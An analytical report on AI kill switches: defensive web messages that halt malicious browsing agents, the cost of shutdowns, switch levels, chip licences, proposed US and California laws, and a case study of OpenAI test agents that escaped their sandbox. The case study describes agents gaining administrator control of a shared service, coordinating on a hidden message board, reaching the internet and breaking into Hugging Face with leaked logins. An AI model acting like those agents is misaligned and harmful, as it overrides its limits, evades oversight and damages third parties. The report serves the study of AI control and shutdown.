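In the best case, AutoGuard immediately stopped 98 per cent of the agents that had not already refused the request. It averaged only 47 per cent across all models and set-ups, about the same as the direct command. Results varied widely between models, and AutoGuard's average fell to 16 per cent when operators had told their agents to ignore such messages. It still stopped the modified Qwen model in 39 per cent of runs. The legal notice stopped that model in fewer than 1 per cent, presumably because removing the model's safety training had also removed its tendency to obey the law.

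The messages also stopped agents doing legitimate work. Lee and colleagues tested this with 250 harmless tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The middle column below counts all harmful requests, including any the model refused before reaching the message.

| Message on the page | Harmful runs it stopped | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 79% |
| Direct command | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
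| Legal notice | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |

AutoGuard has the same false-alarm problem. Suppose 1 in 100 of the agents visiting a website is malicious. Out of 10,000 visits, AutoGuard would stop about 50 of the 100 malicious agents, but it would also cause about 5,600 harmless tasks to fail, or 112 for every malicious agent stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the messages only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms, which would limit the disruption.

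The success rates are also optimistic because the tests guaranteed that an agent would read the message. A real agent might never visit the page, or might process it in a way that removes the message. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once, tested only agents that browse the web, and did not measure whether stopping an agent prevented the harm. Stopping one run also leaves the model intact, so whoever launched the agent can start it again with instructions to ignore the message.

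This kind of switch may also get weaker as agents improve. Developers are trying to stop agents from obeying text they find on web pages, because criminals use such text to hijack them. An agent that ignores a criminal's hidden instructions may also ignore a defender's. Lee and colleagues would prefer a standard channel through which a website could prove its identity and state rules that agents must follow, but a criminal running a modified open model could leave out that channel.

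## Why operators hesitate to shut systems down

An organisation may know that something is wrong with its machines and still leave them running, because stopping them is expensive from the start. Two shutdowns after cyberattacks, at an American pipeline in 2021 and a British carmaker in 2025, give an idea of the cost.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, and supplies about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network and told the control-room supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began closing the pipeline at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of it by 6:10. The company's chief executive gave this timeline to the US Senate a month later, in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021).

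The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, had encrypted Colonial's office systems. The computers that run the pipeline are on a separate network, and a month later investigators had found no evidence that DarkSide had reached it. Colonial's staff shut the pipeline down because they didn't know how far the attackers had got and wanted to keep the malware away from the controls. The encryption then prolonged the outage, because Colonial needed some of the affected office systems to restart the pipeline safely.

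The pipeline took 15 minutes to close but did not begin returning to service until the evening of 12 May, more than five days later. It normally carries about 100 million gallons a day, so the halt held up roughly 500 million gallons. In the hearing record, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 filling stations had no fuel. Blount said people had filled bags with petrol and fought in queues.

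The consequences of staying shut also influenced Colonial's decision to pay DarkSide a $4.4 million ransom on 8 May, before anyone knew how much of the network the attack had affected. Blount said he wanted every available means of restarting quickly. The US government later recovered most of the bitcoins. But the decryption key Colonial had bought worked imperfectly, and the company was still restoring seven finance systems in the week of the hearing.

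Colonial's shutdown was costly, but the company hardly hesitated. Everyone there had the authority to stop work if they thought the system was unsafe, and staff had trained to use that authority. The ransom note was also a very clear warning.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

On 2 September 2025 the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had responded to an attack by "proactively shutting down our systems". JLR described its sales and production as severely disrupted, and its British factories made no cars for about five weeks.

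Nobody outside JLR can say how much of the halt was a precaution and how much was caused by damage. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* that the attackers used a new kind of ransomware but apparently never demanded money, which is one reason several security specialists suspect sabotage. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), an independent body that grades British cyber incidents, noted that unusually few technical details had emerged. It inferred from the shutdown that JLR saw at least a significant risk to its factory equipment, although the restart in early October suggested that any damage there was limited.

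The Centre estimated the total cost to British organisations at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. These figures come from a model, not JLR's accounts. Each week without production cost JLR's British operations about £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs. Five such weeks come to £540 million, less than a third of the total. Much of the rest came from losses at suppliers and a gradual recovery, which the Centre assumed would last until January 2026. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon, whom Muncaster quotes, put the cost to JLR itself at about $350 million for the financial year. That is far below JLR's share of the Centre's estimate, and the two figures probably count different things.

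Part of the delay was deliberate. Palmer (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that Ashish Shrestha, then JLR's head of information security, had 30,000 people come on site to reset their passwords. He had seen no sign that staff accounts were generally compromised, but an intruder who controlled an account could have changed its password remotely. He also told Muncaster's publication that his team took its time so that the attackers couldn't strike again. Removing intruders this carefully makes every shutdown more expensive.

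JLR's suppliers had no say in any of this. Some cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a personally backed loan to stay in business. On 25 September JLR was still working through a backlog of payments to them. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the supply chain, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. When production restarted in October, JLR offered to pay suppliers early.

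### Known flaws left open

Hesitation is easier to observe in how organisations treat flaws they already know about. Installing a patch often means testing it and then restarting a system that seems to be working well. The restart is a small planned shutdown, and people put off patching to avoid it, as victims of the Slammer worm had done.

The delays are still long. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found in 2025 that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks, and completely fixed only about 54 per cent of them during the year. In the 2026 edition, exploited flaws became the most common way for attackers to get in for the first time, accounting for 31 per cent of breaches, as IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports. JLR may have been an example. The intruders entered its network through flaws in outdated software months before the attack,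 according to InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times investigation.

Reluctance to interrupt a service explains only part of this delay. Verizon's researchers attribute much of it to there being more flaws than anyone has time to fix. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a system that its owner can restart only on Sunday nights will also accumulate more unfixed flaws.

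### When stopping is worth the cost

A simple rule helps to separate reasonable hesitation from bad judgement. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, L the loss that stopping would avoid, and C the cost of stopping. On average, stopping pays if

p × L > C

or, put another way, if p is greater than C/L.

Suppose that stopping a system costs 5 million and would avoid a loss of 200 million. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 5/200, or 2.5 per cent. An intrusion alert that is right 1 per cent of the time, like those in the earlier example of false alarms, does not justify the stop, because 1 per cent of 200 million is 2 million, less than the cost of stopping. An operator is right to ignore that alert, even though one time in a hundred the intrusion will be real and the decision will look terrible afterwards.

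| Situation | Cost of stopping | Loss the decision-maker counts | Threshold | Stop on a 1% alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 5 million | 200 million | 2.5% | No |
| Full stop, after half the damage is done | 5 million | 100 million | 5% | No |
| Full stop, when others bear nine tenths of the loss | 5 million | 20 million | 25% | No |
| Narrower stop that avoids the same loss | 0.1 million | 200 million | 0.05% | Yes |

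Blount told the senators that even a "one percent chance" of a compromised control system justified closing the pipeline. By this rule, that is true only if a compromise would have cost more than 100 times as much as the shutdown. It might have, if an intruder could have caused an explosion or damaged equipment that takes months to replace. But Blount was defending a decision already made, and he gave no figures for either cost.

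L, the loss that a shutdown would prevent, may be much less than the total loss from an attack. It is smaller if the operator detects the attack late or the shutdown misses some copies of the system. The weaknesses described in earlier sections therefore also make operators less willing to act, because an operator who doubts that the switch will work has less reason to use it.

### The value of waiting

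Operators can also investigate before deciding, which is sometimes better than stopping immediately, even when p is above the threshold. Suppose an alert has a 10 per cent chance of being real, an hour's work would show whether it is, and a real attack would do 20 million of damage in that hour. Stopping now costs 5 million. Investigating first costs only the hour's work if the alert is false. If it is real, there is also 20 million in damage and 5 million for the stop. The average is 2.5 million plus the hour's work, so investigating is cheaper.

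In general, waiting is better if

p × (d + C) < C

where d is the damage done while the operator finds out. This assumes that stopping is still worthwhile once the hour is up. If the attack moved as fast as NotPetya and did all 200 million of damage within the hour, investigating first would cost 20 million on average, four times as much as stopping.

Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the threat is slow and further investigation is likely to reduce the operators' uncertainty. If an intruder hides well, operators may be just as unsure after another day of watching, while the damage continues.

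### When others bear the loss

A company that decides for itself whether to shut a system down tends to count only the losses it will have to pay for. If it would bear the whole cost of a stop but only a tenth of the loss from an attack, the probability of an attack at which it would stop rises from 2.5 per cent to 25 per cent. It would keep the system running through warnings that ought to make it stop, even if its managers calculated the company's own costs correctly.

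JLR bore just over half of the £1.9 billion in losses from the cyber attack, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025). Before the attack, a JLR manager weighing a weekend's downtime for repairs against the risk of a breach would have had little commercial reason to consider the losses that fell on others.

The same problem can make a company stop too soon. Colonial's shutdown also hurt drivers and airports, and a company that ignored that harm would have closed the pipeline on weaker evidence than the public might want. Whether a company is more likely to stop too soon or too late depends on who would be harmed by stopping and who by continuing. An AI developer that stops a model loses revenue and angers customers, and it feels most of those effects directly, while a dangerous model could harm anyone.

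### Making stops cheaper

Reducing C is often easier than improving the evidence. In the table above, a stop that costs 0.1 million is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 0.05 per cent, so the 1 per cent alert easily justifies it. This assumes that a narrower stop would avoid the same loss, although it might miss part of the threat. But at a 1 per cent chance of a real attack, the stop is still worthwhile as long as it avoids more than 10 million of damage, a twentieth of the total.

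A shutdown is also less disruptive if it is easy to undo. Colonial kept its pipeline under pressure during the shutdown so that it could restart sooner, and sent people to read the gauges by hand. An AI developer could similarly save the state of a long-running job before pausing it, so that a false alarm would set the work back a few hours instead of weeks. An operator who knows that a mistaken shutdown will be easy to reverse can act on a suspicion without first convincing senior managers.

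### Switching off an AI that people depend on

As organisations give more of their work to AI, switching it off becomes more disruptive. The Cyber Monitoring Centre contrasted JLR, where one company's stoppage spread through its suppliers, with the faulty CrowdStrike software that disrupted thousands of organisations at the same time. Switching off a widely used AI model could cause both kinds of disruption, because every customer would lose the service at once and the effects would then spread to the people those customers serve.

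*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that such a switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and argues that organisations need a plan for a shutdown. This is a forecast, but the pipeline shows how a fallback can disappear. During the outage, Colonial ran small parts of its system by hand and considered doing so everywhere, but decided that repairing the computers would be quicker. Blount explained that many of the people who used to run such systems manually had retired or were about to. A benefits office that has used a model to sort claims for ten years may likewise have nobody left who remembers how to sort them by hand.

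Continuity plans can slow this down. An office could keep a second supplier and have its staff process some claims by hand every month. Both cost money in years when nothing goes wrong, so they are easy to cut. A second supplier helps only if its product doesn't rely on the same underlying model, and the customer may not know whether it does.

Competition gives developers another reason to wait. A developer that pauses its best model may lose customers to a rival, some of them permanently. It may also doubt that pausing would prevent much harm if the rival's model has the same fault. In terms of the rule, competition raises C and lowers L. An order that applied to every developer would reduce both effects, because customers could not switch to a rival and no similar model would still be running.

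It is often unclear who can order an AI system to be shut down. At Colonial Pipeline, a control-room supervisor could close the whole pipeline. With AI, the developer, the cloud company and the customer may each control a different part of the system, and each can reasonably think the decision belongs to somebody else. A hospital can stop using a model, but it can't shut the model down for other users, and it may not know enough about the danger to ask for a wider shutdown.

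Members of the US Congress proposed several bills on the subject in 2026. McEachran describes three of them:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from late July, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents.
- The AI Emergency Button Act followed on 24 September.

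A legal duty to stop would make it harder for a developer to leave the decision to someone else. If the penalties were large enough, it could also make the developer take harm to the public into account. But somebody would still have to judge whether a particular system might cause a catastrophe, probably on incomplete evidence and with the developer's lawyers involved.

### Would a catastrophic threat end the hesitation?

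One might object that all of this concerns ordinary losses, and that if an AI threatened a catastrophe, L would be so large that no sensible person would worry about petrol queues or missed car sales.

Operators can act quickly when the danger is plain. Colonial Pipeline's staff shut down their pipeline within about 75 minutes of finding the ransom note, even though it had never been completely shut before, apart from a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium. People facing an obvious catastrophe would probably act at least as fast. The decision is harder earlier, when the evidence could still mean several things. OpenAI faced such a decision in June 2026 and let the run continue.

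Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1 trillion dollars and that stopping a widely used system would cost 5 billion. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100 expects a stop to prevent 10 billion dollars in losses and wants to stop. A colleague who agrees about how bad the catastrophe would be but puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 expects a stop to prevent only 100 million and wants to carry on. If the catastrophe's cost were high enough, both would want to stop, but they would then also want to stop for almost any warning, however weak.

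Frequent stops are hard to sustain. If a warning with one chance in 200 of being real arrived every week, an operator who followed the rule would stop the system each time and wait nearly four years, on average, for the first real emergency. Each stop would cost 5 billion dollars, whether or not the warning was real. By the third month, customers would be leaving and the people who ordered the stops would probably have lost the authority to order more.

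Operators also cannot easily prove that an early stop was right. Queues were visible after Colonial closed its pipeline, but nobody can show what would have happened if the fuel had kept flowing. Managers who stop an AI early will face the same problem. If they wait for evidence that everyone accepts, they may get it only after some of the damage is done.

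## Kinds of AI kill switch and what each can stop

How much disruption a kill switch causes depends largely on what it acts on. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everyone's work there, while cancelling one agent's password may affect nobody else. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes switches at many levels, from the hardware that runs a model to the software through which it acts.

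Whoever has technical control at each level may not be the company that made the AI. They can usually choose between a narrow stop and a broad one. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. A broader stop is likely to disrupt more unrelated work.

### Six places to stop an AI

The table applies this approach to six levels. A credential is a password or key that lets a program use a service.

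| Level | Who controls it | What it stops | What it misses | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Whoever deployed the agent | That agent's next actions | Other copies, and programs it has already started | The agent's legitimate work |
| Credential | Whoever issued it | The agent's use of one service | Other services, and other credentials the agent holds | Any person or program sharing the credential |
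| Model service | The developer, or a company hosting the model | Every agent that calls the model through the service | Copies of the weights elsewhere | One customer, or all of them if the whole model goes |
| Network | A company's own staff, or an internet provider | Traffic to and from the blocked addresses | Whatever keeps running behind the block | Other traffic on the same connections |
| Chip | The data centre, or whoever can lock the chip remotely | Programs on that chip | Copies on other chips | Other customers' work on the same chip |
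| Data centre | Its owner | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings | Every other customer |

Kill switches at the agent and credential levels are best used when the evidence of danger is weak, because a mistaken stop there does little harm. They are also the easiest to get around. An agent with enough access can start a second program or create a new login that still works after the agent is stopped.

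MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, has developed a product called Agent Kill Switch that works at these levels. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account in an emergency, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but blocking credentials probably wouldn't stop an agent that uses a service MuleSoft's software doesn't manage or that has found somebody else's password.

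### A misused account, a loose agent and a copy abroad

If a customer is using a hosted model to write malware, the developer can suspend the account without affecting anyone else. Feldgoise and colleagues also list blocking the customer's internet address, blocking the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and disconnecting chips. These are worse first choices because the customer can switch to another address in minutes, honest customers may use the same harness, and a chip that serves a popular model usually handles many people's requests at once.

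Suspending the account doesn't delete the malware the customer already has. He can also open another account under a false name or move to an open-weight model. But the developer can act alone and loses almost nothing by doing so, so it has little reason to wait.

Suppose an agent has escaped from a test and is moving through its developer's internal network. Suspending customers' accounts won't stop it, because it isn't using one. The developer can stop the agent's run, but if the agent has started other programs or copied passwords, the developer must also cancel credentials and disconnect part of the network. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an escape the developer hasn't noticed would take several broader switches and more coordination.

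Reach is a smaller problem here, because one company controls most of the levels. Finding out what the agent has accessed is harder. A developer that can't find out may have to cancel every password and disconnect the whole internal network, which stops its staff from working. Customers could keep using the developer's service if that service ran on a separate network.

In the third case, somebody has copied a model's weights and is running them in a foreign data centre. None of the developer's switches affects that copy. The model's victims can cancel any credentials it has stolen, and network operators can block traffic from the data centre until whoever runs the model finds another route. Only the data centre's owner or the host country's government can cut the power. A lock inside the chip might still work from a distance if the chipmaker built it in before selling the chip.

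### Licences for chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed a licensing lock for AI chips in 2024. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) explains the mechanism, although it opposes the idea. Data centres would need an "operating license" for their AI chips and would have to renew the keys periodically to keep the chips unlocked. The licensing authority could stop a chip remotely by not renewing its key, but it would have to know whose licence to withhold, or else stop everybody's chips.

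A shorter licence lets the authority stop a chip sooner, but it also means that an outage of the licensing service stops more chips by accident. Suppose each licence lasts for a time T, chips renew at the last moment, and renewals are spread evenly over time. Once the authority decides to stop a chip, the chip will run for another T/2 on average and T at most. If the licensing service breaks down for a time h, shorter than T, a fraction h/T of the chips will stop.

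| Length of licence | Average delay before a deliberate stop | Share of chips that a 12-hour breakdown stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 1.7% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 50% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 100% |

A 30-day licence would be much too slow against a threat that doubled every day. The one-minute signal that Nitzberg suggested would be fast enough for most purposes, but every licensed data centre would then depend on one service that must never fail. Renewing early would help a little. If chips renewed halfway through a licence of length T, an outage shorter than T/2 would stop none of them, but the average delay before a deliberate stop would rise to three quarters of T.

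Versions of the technology already exist, according to Axios, but CNAS thinks they need to be made harder to bypass. It also thinks countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the lock. Even then, the lock would not affect chips sold without it, and small models can run on consumer graphics cards. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among several controls on data centres, including limits on the connections between chips and checks on what kind of work the chips are doing.

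Chip licences are therefore a long-term project that might help with a large model abroad. The bills of 2026 mostly concern switches that developers could build now.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that, a day earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that an agent escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

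The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system through a hosted or similar service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

Each company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to take the risk to critical infrastructure into account.

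The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
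- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

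Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the House bill is narrower because an incident must already have occurred, but also broader because the third and fourth kinds of incident need not have hurt anyone. Read literally, those kinds could include an agent that does a pointless extra task and leaves it out of its report, so a good deal would depend on officials responding in proportion to the incident.

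The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and other structured testing. This makes sense, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shortly before the bill was introduced were being tested when they got out. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left it, but a company's lawyers could dispute this, probably in the middle of an emergency.

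Timing may be a bigger weakness. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and a threat that doubled daily could grow from one copy to 32,768 in that time. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report within seven days, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). In seven days, the same threat could grow to 128 copies. A frightened company would probably report before the deadline. But the government can't order a timely stop until it learns of the incident, from the company or some other way.

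The maximum fine would be severe for a company that only just qualified, since revenue of $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and could afford the fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which might deter it more.

Of the three cases above, the bill fits the misused account best. It could also help with an agent loose inside a large developer's network, if somebody reported it early and the testing exclusion didn't apply. It would do little about a copy abroad, because the people running a stolen model are unlikely to earn $500 million from it or to obey a US order. Rep. Ted Lieu seems to have the first two cases in mind. His *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) bases the urgency on hacks by advanced closed-weight models, which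 run mainly on hardware their developers control.

The bill was still in committee when Hall reported on it in mid-September, and it has not become law. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill S. 5417 and a bill from Representative Thomas Kean Jr. among the proposals to require AI kill switches, but neither has become law.

### California and Britain

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law, including how to require a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement two years earlier. He changed his position after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations.

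The recommendations came out on 18 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that state officials would be able to order an immediate shutdown of a system they consider dangerous if its developer refuses to contain it. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

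Unlike the House bill, California's proposal would have the state step in when a company refuses to act, so the people who know the system best get the first chance to stop it. That avoids many mistaken orders, but it delays the shutdown if the company keeps asking for more time to investigate. The proposal has no legal force yet. State legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

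The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The reason, which Hale (2026) puts in the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is that a British switch would not protect Britain from superintelligent systems created in the United States. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch for protection from foreign AI, but a weaker argument against having one at all. British officials could still want the power to stop a model in a British data centre, or to cut off a foreign service that was attacking British hospitals. California is in a stronger position than Britain because some of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

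### The case for a rehearsed stop

The best argument for a legal kill switch is that a tested stop with clear authority is better than improvisation, even if it doesn't work every time. Maersk's technicians had to improvise and were too late, whereas Colonial Pipeline's staff could act quickly because the company had already decided who could stop the pipeline and had trained them.

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials may have to work out several things before they order a stop, including where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to check that the stop worked. Only the first question has to wait for the incident. A developer could answer most of the others in advance, and should do so before an agent is loose in its network.

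Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch system work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly asks whether anyone knows what evidence should trigger a shutdown, who can order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Both criticisms apply to a legal power that lacks these details, and both are good reasons to write the details into law.

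A legal order would also help overcome companies' reluctance to shut down their AI systems. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when one is trivial to build. An order gives managers an excuse to offer customers and investors, although an order to one company doesn't stop its rivals from running their own systems.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the House bill as a "commonsense safeguard" in MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. That seems fair for large hosted models. If a company earns hundreds of millions of dollars from a model, requiring it to know how to turn the model off is not a heavy burden.

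### The switch as a target

Critics object that a powerful switch is itself dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this claim in its title and dismisses the rogue-AI scenarios behind the House bill as science fiction. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warns that a remote lock on chips would attract hackers and could let hostile governments shut down projects they dislike.

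The worry about hardware has a precedent in the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip from the 1990s, which had a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. CNAS (2024) notes that the chip was supposed to improve security but had severe privacy and security flaws. CNAS still supports controls in chips but wants more research on making them secure.

The CrowdStrike outage gives an idea of the possible scale. CrowdStrike is a security company that frequently updates the software it runs on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Many of the computers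 crashed every time they started, so they couldn't download the correction and technicians had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers would take more than two million hours of work.

CrowdStrike had a trusted channel to a great many machines and crashed them through a single mistake, with no attacker involved. A licensing service for all advanced AI chips would have a similar channel to a much larger share of its market, and an attacker who got into it could choose the worst moment to use it. A stopped model would be easier to restart than a crashed laptop because its operator could do it centrally, but a hospital that relied on the model would be without it until then.

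The objection is much stronger against chip licences than against the House bill, under which the Secretary would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out. DW points out that this scheme relies on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. That is a weakness if a company is slow to comply, but it is also a protection, because someone who broke into CISA's computers would still have to convince the developer that a forged order was real. An intruder or a disgruntled employee could still target the developer's internal controls.

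Dividing the authority among several key-holders can protect those controls, for example by letting any three of five people order a stop together. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being bribed or hacked, the chance that an attacker gets three keys is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key-holder. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that fewer than three can respond is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one person. Requiring all five would be a mistake, because at least one would be unreachable about 41 per cent of the time.

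In practice the chances are not independent. If all five keys use the same software, one flaw can expose them all, and if all five people work in the same office, one network failure can cut them all off. Collecting three approvals also takes time. A sensible rule would require several people to approve a worldwide shutdown but let one engineer on duty pause a single agent.

Narrow scope limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks. A switch that can stop only one agent or account is hardly worth stealing. A company could give each region or service its own switch, with separate credentials and no master control, so that an intruder would have to capture them one at a time. Stopping everything would then take longer in the rare case where that is necessary.

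Drills would show whether any of this works. A developer could start by shutting down an old version of a model, or one region's service, at a quiet time. It would learn how long the stop took, whether any copies kept running and which customers had no fallback. The House bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop and would have CISA check after an order, but it does not explicitly require drills. California's proposal that developers demonstrate a shutdown comes closer to requiring them. A useful drill would include the restart, because staff who have never brought a service back will be slower to turn it off.

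## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI owned the computers the agents ran on and had the authority to stop them at any time. It began stopping them 54 days after some of its staff first saw agents getting around their restrictions, and six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended.

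### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to Artifactory, a shared service from which agents could download software packages. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around that time a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

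Most of the later activity came from agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the tasks with reduced safeguards to find out the most its models could do. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package service, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

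Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an outage of the package service. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

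On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of those servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* puts the campaign, from 9 to 13 July, at about 17,600 logged actions, or roughly 160 an hour.

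Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

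Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, and that afternoon responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July the responders asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials they had found, but Hugging Face had already replaced them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

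### The delays

OpenAI published many of the times to the minute, so the delays are easy to calculate.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees messages and internet access, about 26 May | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 54 days |
| On-call staff let the run continue, 27 June | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | 22 days |
| Rebuilt package service comes online, 6 July, 01:16 | Agents are back on the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours |
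| Agents are back on the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | Alert that leads to the shutdown, 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| First confidential data leaves Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

After the agents returned to the internet, OpenAI took a little over nine days to notice them, even though it had launched them and kept records of what they did. Mandiant reports a median of nine days for organisations that find intruders themselves.

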